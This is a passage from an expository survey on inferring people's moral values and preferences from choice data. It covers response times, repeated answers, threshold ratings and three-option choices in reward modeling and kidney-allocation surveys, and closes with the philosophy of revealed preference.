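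Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. Two of these models will differ somewhat even if the person's values are fixed, because 60 noisy answers don't determine eight weights precisely. Better evidence of real change is that agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, which constant noise would not cause. The trend was small, though, with a correlation of −0.12.

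People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with 147 people for whom both were relatively stable. A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 0.16 higher for the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 0.05. The "5-16%" in the paper's introduction therefore means percentage points, not a relative increase.

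Some of that difference is unavoidable, because random switching lowers the highest accuracy any model can reach. But in three of four tests, errors in the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training. Testing these models on held-out answers from the same session would have made them look more accurate than they were a few days later.

### Why fatigue, indecision and reconsideration look alike

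Suppose three people answer the same question about patients A and B eight times:

| Person | Answers in order | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Gets tired and starts guessing | A A A A A B A B | 75% |
| Is undecided throughout | A B A A A B A A | 75% |
| Changes their mind | A A A A A A B B | 75% |

A logit model with fixed weights gives all three people the same utility gap, ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 in favour of A. The likelihood is a product, so the order of the answers doesn't affect it. The model treats every B as a random departure from a constant preference for A. That is roughly right for the second person. It understates how firmly the first person favoured A when alert, and it predicts that the third person will usually choose A, an answer they have given up.

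A researcher who keeps the order of a participant's choices can check how the model's weights change over the session. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion, that suggests fatigue, while a change in their ratios suggests reconsideration. But tired people may also simplify the task by looking only at the attribute they care about most, which changes the ratios too.

Keswani and colleagues found this pattern in practice. People who answered the repeated questions consistently tended to rely on fewer attributes in later sessions. They may have been saving effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices. An AI system meant to follow their values should use the earlier answers if they were saving effort, but the later ones if they had learned something about their own views. Keswani and colleagues see this ambiguity as a basic limitation of learning from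 choices and recommend asking people for their reasons.

A more detailed model of deliberation does not necessarily help. *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models* examines decision field theory, in which a preference builds up over many small steps while earlier steps fade from memory. Using Swiss data on travellers' routes, the thesis compares the fitted model with a version that has better memory and fewer steps. The two gave choice probabilities within one percentage point of each other in 3,380 of 3,492 cases, so the choices provide little evidence about whether people thought for longer or remembered better.

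### Asking people to imagine that the money is real

Another problem with surveys about paying to save lives is that respondents don't actually have to pay. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) tested a common remedy called a cheap-talk script, which tells respondents that people in surveys often overstate what they would pay and asks them to choose as if the money were real.

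They used the Dutch survey about making more donor organs usable, in which policies differed in monthly health premiums, deaths on the waiting list and patients' quality of life after a transplant. Some of the 651 respondents in the analysis saw no script, some saw the script, and some saw the script and then answered a follow-up question about it. These are the monthly amounts implied by the fitted model:

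| | No script | Script | Script and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 100 lives | €3.72 | €2.79 | €2.39 |
| Better quality of life | €21.09 | €20.14 | €21.27 |
| Avoiding a taboo trade-off, religious people | €3.79 | −€0.57 | €0.70 |
| Avoiding a taboo trade-off, non-religious people | −€2.90 | €1.37 | €2.03 |

The script reduced the value of saving lives by a quarter without the follow-up question and by over a third with it, although the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The value of better quality of life hardly changed. A taboo trade-off here means accepting more deaths or worse quality of life to save money. A negative amount means people accepted such trade-offs more readily than their weights on lives, quality of life and money would predict.

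Without a script, religious respondents would pay €6.69 more than non-religious ones to avoid a taboo trade-off. With either script, that gap disappeared. Estimates by Smeele and colleagues suggest that both groups changed. The amount non-religious people would pay rose by over €4, about as much as the amount for religious people fell. The average across all respondents barely changed, so one group's amount could fall only if the other's rose. Smeele and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap's disappearance to religious people thinking more about costs, and describe the other respondents as largely unaffected.

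Smeele and colleagues warn that the results show a change in what people expressed, not necessarily in their moral convictions. They had no real payments to compare with the answers, and the script may have encouraged people to think about consequences and costs. A researcher who calls €3.72 an exaggeration has to assume that people's answers reflect their values better when they think about their budgets. A critic could instead assume that the script distracted people from what they cared about. The fitted models can't show which assumption is right, since each describes its own group's answers.

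### People who hide their motives

Some people choose with an audience in mind. The thesis on moral antecedents gives the example of a politician who has to cut one of three welfare programmes. One helps people on the minimum wage, another helps the retired, and people outside the government are unsure whom the third helps. Cutting the third reveals the least about the politician's priorities, but a standard logit model would treat that choice as evidence that the politician places little value on the programme.

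Chorus and colleagues proposed a model of such behaviour in 2021. The decision-maker imagines an onlooker who uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the decision-maker's motives after each choice. The decision-maker then balances getting a good outcome against keeping the onlooker uncertain. The onlooker doesn't need to exist, as long as the decision-maker believes somebody may be watching.

The thesis extends the model to a series of choices, where the decision-maker assumes the onlooker remembers the earlier ones. In a kidney survey, a respondent who had favoured several young patients might pick an older one to avoid seeming prejudiced. Under a standard model, that answer would count as an error, or as evidence of a weaker preference for the young.

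The thesis tested whether an analyst could recover people's weights despite the concealment by simulating people with known weights and varying how much they wanted to hide them. The fitted model recovered the weights without bias, although the estimates became less certain as people hid more. This is encouraging, but in the simulation the analyst had the right model of how people conceal their motives. With real respondents, an analyst would have to guess who people think is watching and what they want to hide.

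### A cultural difference in values or in bias

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* attributes a cultural difference to error instead of values. The study builds on earlier work in which American students rated the value of objects and people, including a nun, a soldier, an orphan and a terrorist, against a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The researchers gave British and Chinese students dilemmas in which one person or group was about to die, and the student could save them by letting another die instead.

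In the study's model, a decision-maker gathers evidence about which side is worth more until the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, "act" or "do nothing". The American ratings determine how clear the evidence is. A bias parameter can move the starting point closer to one threshold, so reaching it takes less evidence.

With the American ratings and no bias, the model closely matched the average choices and response times of 58 British students who chose between groups (r² = 0.91). The same model fitted poorly for 39 Chinese students (r² = 0.32), but moving its starting point 57% of the way towards "do nothing" raised r² to 0.93. The researchers conclude that the two cultures share the same values and that Chinese students have a stronger bias towards inaction.

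That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The model uses the American ratings for everyone, so cultural differences in how much people value a nun or a soldier can't appear as differences in value. The r² figures describe group averages, which can hide disagreement between individuals. The researchers also removed anyone whose choices matched the American ratings no better than chance, assuming they weren't paying attention. This rule would also have removed a student who sincerely held very different values, though it removed only six people across the three experiments. All the participants were students or members of a university panel, and most people anywhere would probably agree on many of the pairs, such as an orphan and a terrorist.

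The most important assumption is that a tendency to do nothing is a bias. Write v for how much more the threatened group is worth than the bystanders, and b for the pull towards inaction. A logit model of the same choices would be

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − b)))

Here b could be a habit that people would like to correct, or a moral objection to causing a death oneself, which many philosophers defend. Either way, the choice probabilities are the same. Response times can help show whether people start closer to one answer, but a person may start there because of a principle.

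The researchers interpret the starting point as a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. On their account, Chinese students regard wrongly causing a death as worse, relative to wrongly failing to act, than British students do. But how bad each mistake is seems to be a moral question, so the parameter meant to separate bias from values may be measuring a difference in values.

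## Extra data that narrow down the possible explanations

In the kidney survey, Tom chose less reliably than Ines, and his choices could not show whether he cared less or answered carelessly. The survey could also have recorded how long they both took to answer, or asked them to rate single patients, pick one patient out of three, answer the same question twice, or say how sure they were. Each of these kinds of data would rule out some explanations that single choices between two patients leave open, if an assumption about the new data holds.

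### How response times separate haste from weak preference

The drift-diffusion model describes both what a person chooses and how long the choice takes. The person's evidence starts at zero and drifts towards patient A at an average rate of v, the utility gap between A and B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary b, and B if it reaches −b. A higher boundary means the person needs more evidence before choosing.

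Write W for the evidence and p for the probability of choosing A. The average of exp(−2vW) stays at 1 throughout, because the drift lowers it exactly as much as the noise raises it. When the person decides, W is either b or −b, so

p·exp(−2bv) + (1 − p)·exp(2bv) = 1

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2b as the scale. Anyone who ignores the times is therefore back with the ordinary model, in which only the product of b and v matters. The average response time is (b/v)·tanh(bv), where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and this depends on b and v separately. Suppose patient A has one more dependent than patient B:

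| Person | v | b | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Tom, if he cares half as much | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Tom, if he cares as much but decides hastily | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

If Tom cares less, he takes a little longer than Ines. If he is hasty, he takes less than a third of her time.

Response times don't fix the scale of utility, because multiplying the drift, the boundary and the noise in the evidence by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times. The model sets the scale by fixing this noise at 1, so if Tom's evidence might be noisier than Ines's, the two still have no common unit of utility.

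### Estimating the average of an anonymous group

If each choice of A is scored +1 and each choice of B is scored −1, then for one person, or for people with identical preferences, v equals b times the average score divided by the average time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies a drift-diffusion model to groups whose members share the same weights, and fixes b at ½ for everyone.

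This calculation fails when people disagree. In the earlier group, one person in ten prefers A by 10 units and the other nine prefer B by 0.223. Choices split evenly, so the average score is zero whatever the average time. But with b at ½, those who strongly prefer A answer in about 0.05 units of time and the others in about 0.25. The model also implies that each person is equally quick whichever patient they choose, so answers in favour of A are faster on average only because they include those of the people who strongly prefer A.

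Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this difference to estimate the average utility gap from a single answer per person. Each answer z is +1 or −1, and it counts for more if it came quickly:

average gap ≈ (1/n) Σ zᵢ·w(tᵢ)

The weight w depends on the response time t and the boundary b. With cₖ = (2k + 1)b and both sums running over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it is

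w(t) = Σ (cₖ²/t − 1)·exp(−cₖ²/2t) / Σ (−1)ᵏ·cₖ·exp(−cₖ²/2t)

If b is 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4.0, one after 0.5 units has a weight of 1.0, and one after a full unit has a weight of 0.16. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weighting that gives the right average for every possible v. In the example, it gives the correct value, 0.80 in favour of A.

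The researcher also has to find b. Echenique and colleagues compute L(λ), the average of exp(−λt) over all the answers, for a large λ, so that only the fastest answers contribute much. As λ grows, −ln L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b, whatever the mix of preferences. Combining the values at λ and 4λ makes the estimate converge faster. To estimate average weights on several attributes, they run an ordinary linear regression of z·w(t) on the differences between the options.

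In simulations with up to ten million answers, this method's error kept shrinking, while the error of a pooled Bradley–Terry model levelled off even though the researchers gave that model the true boundary.

The researchers also used real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's roughly 140 answers and used the average of these fits as the target. They compared the weights on money and delay estimated from anonymous samples with this target, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the ratio of the weights is exactly right. The new method reached about 0.998, and the pooled model stayed at 0.993 to 0.994.

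Both scores are high, and the target comes from choices alone. With this target, a very consistent person counts as having strong preferences, which is the assumption in dispute when researchers compare people. Echenique and colleagues say that the test is "not an identification claim", only evidence that response times carry information about the average.

### If some people are more cautious than others

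The method assumes everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving everyone the same scale in the Bradley–Terry model. If Tom gives only one answer, the method therefore assumes he isn't hasty and can't test whether he is.

If boundaries differ, the estimate of b provably converges to the lowest boundary in the group, which can badly distort the average. Suppose half the group has a boundary of 0.5 and the other half, who are more cautious, has a boundary of 1. The estimate settles at 0.5, and a numerical calculation shows that the formula then counts a cautious person's mild preference at only about a tenth of its true size. The average would mostly reflect the preferences of people who answer fast, even though the method is meant to account for how strong each preference is.

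Echenique and colleagues say that the error in b is small if the boundaries lie close together. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group if caution differs between groups the researcher can observe, such as people using different survey layouts.

Reading time causes a similar problem. If everyone spends the same fixed time reading before weighing the options, an extended version of the method can estimate that time and subtract it. Reading times that vary from person to person remain an open problem. One suggestion for long chatbot replies is to treat reading difficulty as another attribute that affects the drift. But the drift always favours one of the two replies, whereas a long text can slow people down whichever reply they choose.

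### Whether a slow moral answer signals indifference

In the drift-diffusion model, slow answers mean that the options are nearly equal in utility, provided the boundary (the amount of evidence needed before answering) is held fixed. A person may hesitate between two similar mugs because neither matters much, and between two patients because both matter a great deal. The model estimates only the difference in utility, so it is correct to treat these cases alike if that difference is close to zero in both. But if people require more evidence when a life is at stake, someone who double-checks a firm view would wrongly appear to have a weak preference.

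*ResponseRank* cites findings that response times often correlate with the utility gaps that models infer from choices alone, as Kim and colleagues found with the Moral Machine. Other studies of moral judgment have found less consistent results. In *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments*, people deciding whether to use experimental treatments generally took longer over harder decisions, and those who chose the treatment did so faster when it was more likely to work. If response times simply measured how strongly they favoured the treatment, a higher risk of harm should have slowed them down, but it had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

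*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* found that people often decided faster when a choice involved a core moral value than when it involved values they cared less about. The researchers conclude that core values produce evidence at a higher rate. But a person who follows a rule such as "never betray a friend" could answer just as fast without comparing anything.

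*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* compared four drift-diffusion models of moral and perceptual choices. In the best one, conflict between the options slowed the drift, and the boundary stayed constant during each decision. But the study defined conflict as 100% minus the evidence, so strong conflict was the same thing as weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't show whether people set a higher boundary when the stakes are higher, because the alternative to a constant boundary was one that shrinks over time.

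Even a fast answer can mislead if the person starts closer to one boundary. The study of British and Chinese students attributed a tendency to do nothing to such a starting point. The formula of Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone starts at zero, so applying it would make quick decisions to do nothing look like strong preferences.

### Rating single options against fixed thresholds

A comparison shows which of two options is better, but not whether either is any good. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives each chatbot reply a mean utility r and a spread s, which covers both noise and disagreement. The probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

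Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As with Nora's utilities, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If the two means are equal, the result is an even split whatever the spreads.

Now suppose raters also judge each reply by itself. They say whether it is at least acceptable, which means a utility above 0, and whether it is excellent, which means a utility above 1:

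| Reply | At least acceptable | Excellent | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 98% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Divisive | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1 |

To get the last two columns, convert each percentage into a position on the normal curve, z₁ for the lower threshold and z₂ for the upper one. With thresholds τ₁ and τ₂,

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  r = τ₁ + s·z₁

The positions for the bland reply are about 2 and −2, which gives a spread of ¼. The positions for the divisive reply are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a spread of 1. Each reply would win half the time in a direct comparison.

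This works only if "acceptable" and "excellent" mean the same thing to everyone. If Tom's utilities, noise and thresholds are all half as large as Ines's, they give identical ratings. The thresholds fix the unit because the researcher assumes that people share them.

The researchers didn't collect such ratings from the people who made the comparisons. They derived the labels from scores given by another reward model or by language-model judges, with thresholds set at chosen percentiles. The spread therefore partly reflects how another model's scores vary, and may be a poor measure of how much people disagree.

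With one judge and one data set, the extra labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model to 80.4%, but accuracy on a second benchmark, PPE-P, fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Information from a capable judge might help any reward model, so the gain doesn't show that the model has separated quality from disagreement.

### Choosing from three options

If half of a group strongly favours younger patients and the other half favours older ones just as strongly, their choices between two patients who differ only in age will split evenly, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a case like this to prove that asking each person to choose once between two options cannot reveal how preferences vary across a population, however many people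 answer.

A third option can reveal the two camps. Say the patients are 30, 50 and 70, and each 20-year step changes utility by 3, upwards for one camp and downwards for the other:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 50 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Almost nobody in either camp puts the 50-year-old first. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Jeremy Fox and others proved in 2012. If each person picks a favourite from at least three options, the choices of infinitely many people determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem has four main conditions:

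- Choices follow the logit model, with the same amount of noise for everyone.
- Attributes vary continuously over a range around zero, which rules out the yes-or-no attributes of Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey.
- The options a person sees have nothing to do with that person's weights.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to determine the distribution.

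*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for normally distributed utilities that can be correlated across options. Choices between pairs can't determine the means and correlations, but choices of the best of three can. One step of the proof is easy to follow. People who prefer j to k either rank j first among i, j and k, or rank i first, then j, then k. So

P(i, then j, then k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three)

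Pairs and favourites together therefore give the probability of every complete ranking.

In practice the gain can be small. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice between phrases. They sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. With choices between two phrases, the best model for each of the opposed types predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of that type's preferences. With choices among three, the figure was 58.4% for both. Models trained with each user's type given, and on more data, reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

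The theorem also assumes that each person follows a logit model, in which adding a third option, C, doesn't change that person's odds of choosing A over B. Under this assumption, a shift in the pooled odds comes from differences between people. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), however, such shifts can happen within one person, and their pattern reveals that person's ranking. The odds also shift for people who minimise regret, in favour of middling options. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask the same people to choose many times, both with and without C.

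### Two answers from the same person

A survey can also ask people the same question twice and record which answers came from the same person. Suppose half of all answers are A. If everyone is tossing a coin, a quarter of people will choose A both times, but if half of them choose A 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, about 49% will.

Shirali and colleagues use such linked answers to correct a pooled model. Write p for one person's probability of choosing A. The share of people who choose A twice estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p across people. Dividing this by the square of the S-shaped curve's slope at the average gap gives an approximate variance V of the utility gaps. The corrected model then predicts

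P(A) ≈ σ(g) + ½·σ″(g)·V

where g is the average gap, σ is the S-shaped curve and σ″ is its second derivative, which measures how it bends.

Suppose half the people prefer A by 2 units and the other half are indifferent, so the true average gap is 1. A is chosen in 69% of answers, from which an ordinary pooled model estimates a gap of 0.80. When asked twice, 51.3% of people choose A both times, compared with the 47.7% expected if everyone were alike. Using this information to correct for differences between people gives an estimate of 1.01.

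The correction is approximate, though, and can fail when a few people have very strong preferences. In the group where one in ten prefers A by 10 units, 27.8% choose A twice. If we swap the patients, so that the one in ten prefers B, 27.8% still choose A twice. Two answers to this question therefore can't show which patient has the higher average, but a third answer can, because 17.9% choose A all three times in the original group and 15.4% do in the swapped one.

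Shirali and colleagues also consider a survey in which every type of person judges every pair. In a simulation, training a reward model only on unanimous judgments raised its agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a chatbot directly on such answers and is guaranteed to reach the best average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results avoids discarding them.

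A researcher with enough varied pairs from one person can estimate that person's weights directly, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that a large reward model would need an impractical number of pairs.

All these methods assume that people's answers are independent once we know their preferences. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, and someone who changes their mind, as some of Keswani and colleagues' participants may have, will look less decided. Linked answers also can't reveal indifference that a forced choice hides. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, hidden answers other than A or B, or both. A "no preference" option would record some of those hidden answers.

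### Asking people how sure they are

A researcher can also ask people how confident or attentive they were, and add a second equation that links their replies to scale. In the generalized logit model, a person's weight β is their scale σₙ times their taste α, so ln β = ln σₙ + ln α. Choices reveal only how the sum varies across people. Suppose the survey also includes an attention test, M₁, and a question about how carefully people answered, M₂. Assume that

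M₁ = a₁ + λ₁·ln σₙ + error
M₂ = a₂ + λ₂·ln σₙ + error

These are measurement equations. If scale is unrelated to taste, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then the covariance of M₁ with ln β is λ₁ times the variance of ln σₙ. The covariance of M₂ with ln β is λ₂ times that variance, and the covariance of M₁ with M₂ is λ₁λ₂ times it. The unknown λs cancel out:

Var(ln σₙ) = Cov(M₁, ln β) × Cov(M₂, ln β) / Cov(M₁, M₂)

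Suppose the three covariances are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, so the variance of ln σₙ is 0.08. If the logarithms of two weights have a covariance of 0.20, scale accounts for 0.08 of it and taste for the other 0.12. In the Danish travel survey, two models fit almost equally well, but one attributed all of the covariance between log weights to scale and the other attributed almost none of it to scale. With two good measures of attention, researchers could have decided between the models.

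It is hard to find measures that reflect scale but not taste. If Tom doesn't care who gets the kidney, he will probably also pay less attention to the questions. Part of his indifference would then appear as noise in the equations. Confidence in a particular answer is even less suitable, because people feel surer both when they make fewer errors and when one option is much better.

Ratings of preference strength carry some information about how reliable an answer is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people said whether one chatbot reply was much better than another, slightly better or about the same. When ten of them judged some of the pairs again three days later, they favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" answers. But a "much better" answer could be reliable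 because the gap between the replies is large or because the rater is careful.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to stated preference strengths and explicitly does not assume that the scale measures rater noise. People may disagree because the task is vague or because they want different things. Reply length can also change the fitted scale even when stated preferences stay the same.

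Asking people what they value or why they chose an option can also help when attributes always occur together. If every young patient in a survey has children, Nora can say whether she was thinking about the patients' age or their children. But what people say they value often differs from what they choose. In the study of moral trade-offs, values inferred from choices had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.50 with values reported on a questionnaire. Without ties, this means that the two rankings put three quarters of all pairs in the same order. The researchers trust the choices more because people had to make them quickly and couldn't easily manage the impression they gave. The questionnaire, however, might be closer to what people believe after reflection.

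### What each kind of data can identify

| Added data | What they can identify | What the researcher must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | The average utility gap in an anonymous group | Everyone has the same boundary, starting point and noise in their evidence, and reading time is fixed |
| Ratings against two thresholds | The mean and spread of each option's utility, with a zero point and unit | Thresholds mean the same to everyone, and utilities are normally distributed |
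| Favourites among three or more options | How weights vary across people | Everyone follows a logit model with the same noise, and attributes vary continuously |
| Two answers per person | Roughly how much people's utility gaps vary, and a better estimate of the average | Earlier answers don't influence later ones, noise is equal, and disagreement is moderate |
| Many varied pairs per person | Each person's weights relative to their noise | Weights stay the same, and the pairs vary every attribute independently |
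| Two separate measures of attention | How much of the variation in weights comes from scale | The measures reflect scale but not taste, and their errors are unrelated |
| Stated reasons | Which considerations a person had in mind | People know their reasons and report them honestly |

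## Whether a fitted utility counts as a value

Suppose a researcher collects all these extra data and knows Nora's utilities exactly. A hospital wants to allocate kidneys according to her values. Whether it can simply use her utilities depends on what a utility is, and economists and philosophers disagree about that.

### Utility as a summary of choices

On one view, a utility is only a compact description of choices. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that economists used to say people maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson said that if the word "utility" is removed from that theory, all that remains is "people do what they do". He had already complained in 1938 that even the newest theories contained "vestigial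 traces" of the concept.

He addressed the problem by asking which observations would refute the claim that somebody is maximising something. If a profit-maximising firm buys more caviar whenever fertiliser becomes more expensive, it must also buy more fertiliser whenever caviar becomes more expensive, even though nobody has tested this. The logit model also makes testable predictions, since Nora's odds of choosing X over Y and Y over Z determine her odds of choosing X over Z. These predictions could fail, so the model isn't circular, even if its utilities correspond to nothing in her mind.

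Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that from about mid-1938 the young Samuelson favoured theories based on ordinal utility, which only ranks options. Moscati therefore finds the common description of him as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility misleading. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a stricter view, arguing that an economic theory's content is what it implies about choices, so evidence from psychology or brain scans can't count for or against it.

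In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) separates three ideas called "revealed preference": a programme for deriving utility functions from choices, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that a preference is just a pattern of choices. If the last claim is right, "Nora values the younger patient more" means only that she would usually choose the younger patient. The statement about her values is then true but adds nothing to the prediction of her choices, and the hospital still needs a reason to choose as she would. Any further question about what she cares about falls outside economics.

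Milton Friedman's 1953 defence of "as if" models has the same limit. He argued that we can easily predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, though no player does. He thought economists should likewise judge a model by its predictions. This argument reasonably defends the predictive claim but doesn't support the other two. If it doesn't matter whether Nora has anything like the fitted weights in mind, a good forecast is no evidence that she would endorse them.

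Even forecasts require some assumptions about motives. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, points out that maximisation has no empirical content until somebody specifies what things people care about. The researcher who listed age, drinking and cancer had already guessed what those things were.

### Acting from commitment

In *Rational fools* (1977), Sen objected that economists had made egoism true by definition, since whatever people chose counted as serving their own interests. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel sick, and from commitment if hearing about it leaves you no worse off but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong.

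Suppose Nora gives a kidney to a 70-year-old who has waited nine years rather than a 30-year-old who has waited one. She may do this because she feels sorry for the person who has waited so long, or because she thinks a hospital must respect its queue, even though she badly wants the 30-year-old to live. The fitted weight on waiting time is the same in both cases. But if a clerical error sent the kidney to the younger patient, she would be disappointed in the first case and might be relieved in the second.

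According to *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, Sen thinks commitment casts doubt on the whole project of representing behaviour as the maximisation of a person's utility. How much this matters depends on what the utility is used for. An economist who used Nora's weights to calculate how much better off a policy makes her would get the wrong answer if she had acted from commitment. A hospital that wanted her moral opinion would want her commitments and might prefer to leave out her sympathies. Neither could tell from the weight on waiting time whether it reflects sympathy or commitment.

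### A choice that rests on a false belief

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, argues that economists cannot define preferences by expected advantage or by choice. He describes them as "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning rankings of options that take account of everything the person considers relevant, including duties. Preferences in this sense already include Sen's commitments, so some of the disagreement between Hausman and Sen is about how to use the word "preference".

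The ranking is subjective because it depends on what the person believes about the options. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what she will choose to eat next.

The same thing can happen in a kidney survey. Suppose Nora cares only about how many years of life a transplant adds, and each year has a weight of 0.2. She believes that a past skin cancer takes six years off the gain, but it really takes off one. The survey lists the years each patient would gain if cancer made no difference, and whether the patient has had cancer:

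| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years to gain, ignoring cancer | 12 | 15 |
| Skin cancer in remission | No | Yes |
| Years Nora expects | 12 | 9 |
| Years the transplant would really add | 12 | 14 |

Nora expects three more years from A, so her utility gap is 0.6 and she chooses A 65% of the time. A model with a weight of 0.2 on each listed year and −1.2 on cancer predicts her choices perfectly. A hospital that followed these weights would give the kidney to A. But Nora wants the kidney to add as many years as possible, and it would add more years for B. If she knew the facts, she would choose B 60% of the time.

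Nora's −1.2 is the product of a value (0.2 per year) and a belief (six years). Somebody else might know that cancer takes off only one year, which accounts for 0.2. The other 1.0 could come from a separate objection to giving kidneys to people who have had cancer. That person would make the same choices as Nora. A researcher could tell them apart by explaining the facts to both and asking again, because only Nora's weight on cancer would shrink. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, the weight of 1.23 on having no cancer may also combine moral views with beliefs about patients' prospects.

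Knowing about a person's mistake can also help us infer what they prefer. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* imagines a person who watches a coin land heads six times and then arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, the same person arranges the opposite. The paper explains that this behaviour makes sense if the person prefers blueberries and wrongly thinks that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Without that assumption about belief, we couldn't tell from the choices which fruit the person prefers.

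Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference, replies that economists can include the chooser's belief in the description of the option. Sam then chose "what she took to be avocado cream", so her preference and choice match again. But researchers can then no longer identify the options from behaviour alone. A researcher who records Patient B as "15 years, cancer" has not recorded what Nora thought she was choosing.

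Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference. He accepts that theories should be testable but denies that testable theories must avoid mentioning mental states. Beck adds that if a preference were just a pattern of choices, it couldn't explain those choices, since "she chose it because she preferred it" would mean "she chose it because she chose it". He suggests functionalism as an alternative, which defines a preference as whatever inner state plays the right causal role between beliefs and actions. A researcher could then treat Nora's utilities as evidence of something real without supposing that she adds up numbers, but they would be evidence only in combination with her beliefs.

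### Duties written as penalties

Isaac discusses another of Sen's examples, a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. No ranking of the three slices explains both choices. But the guest maximises utility both times if utility equals the size of the slice minus a heavy penalty for taking the largest on the plate.

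Philosophers call this move consequentializing. The modeller counts breaking a rule as a bad feature of the outcome, so following the rule becomes a way to get the best outcome. The penalty in the taboo trade-off models works this way.

Stricter duties require more narrowly defined penalties. Suppose a person thinks it wrong to kill one stranger even to stop somebody else from killing two. A penalty on every killing would contradict this judgment, because it would rank one killing above two. The penalty must apply only to killings the person commits. If the person would also refuse to kill one stranger today even to keep themselves from killing two tomorrow, the penalty must apply only to killings they commit now.

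With enough adjustments of this kind, a utility function can reproduce the verdicts of many moral theories. Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore see this as a strength, because it preserves the appealing idea that doing what is best is always permissible while matching common-sense morality in particular cases. Campbell Brown objects that the label "consequentialism" loses its point if what counts as best may differ between agents. He also argues that some theories cannot be represented this way, such as those that allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong.

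A fitted utility model doesn't depend on who wins this debate, because both sides are discussing which acts a theory permits, not a person's reasons for acting. The modeller gives killing a very low utility because the person refuses to kill, but this doesn't show that the person refuses because they compared the outcomes and found that killing scored lower. Isaac distinguishes people who treat keeping a rule as one consideration among others from people who apply it regardless of the details of the case. Either kind of person may choose consistently enough for a utility function to fit.

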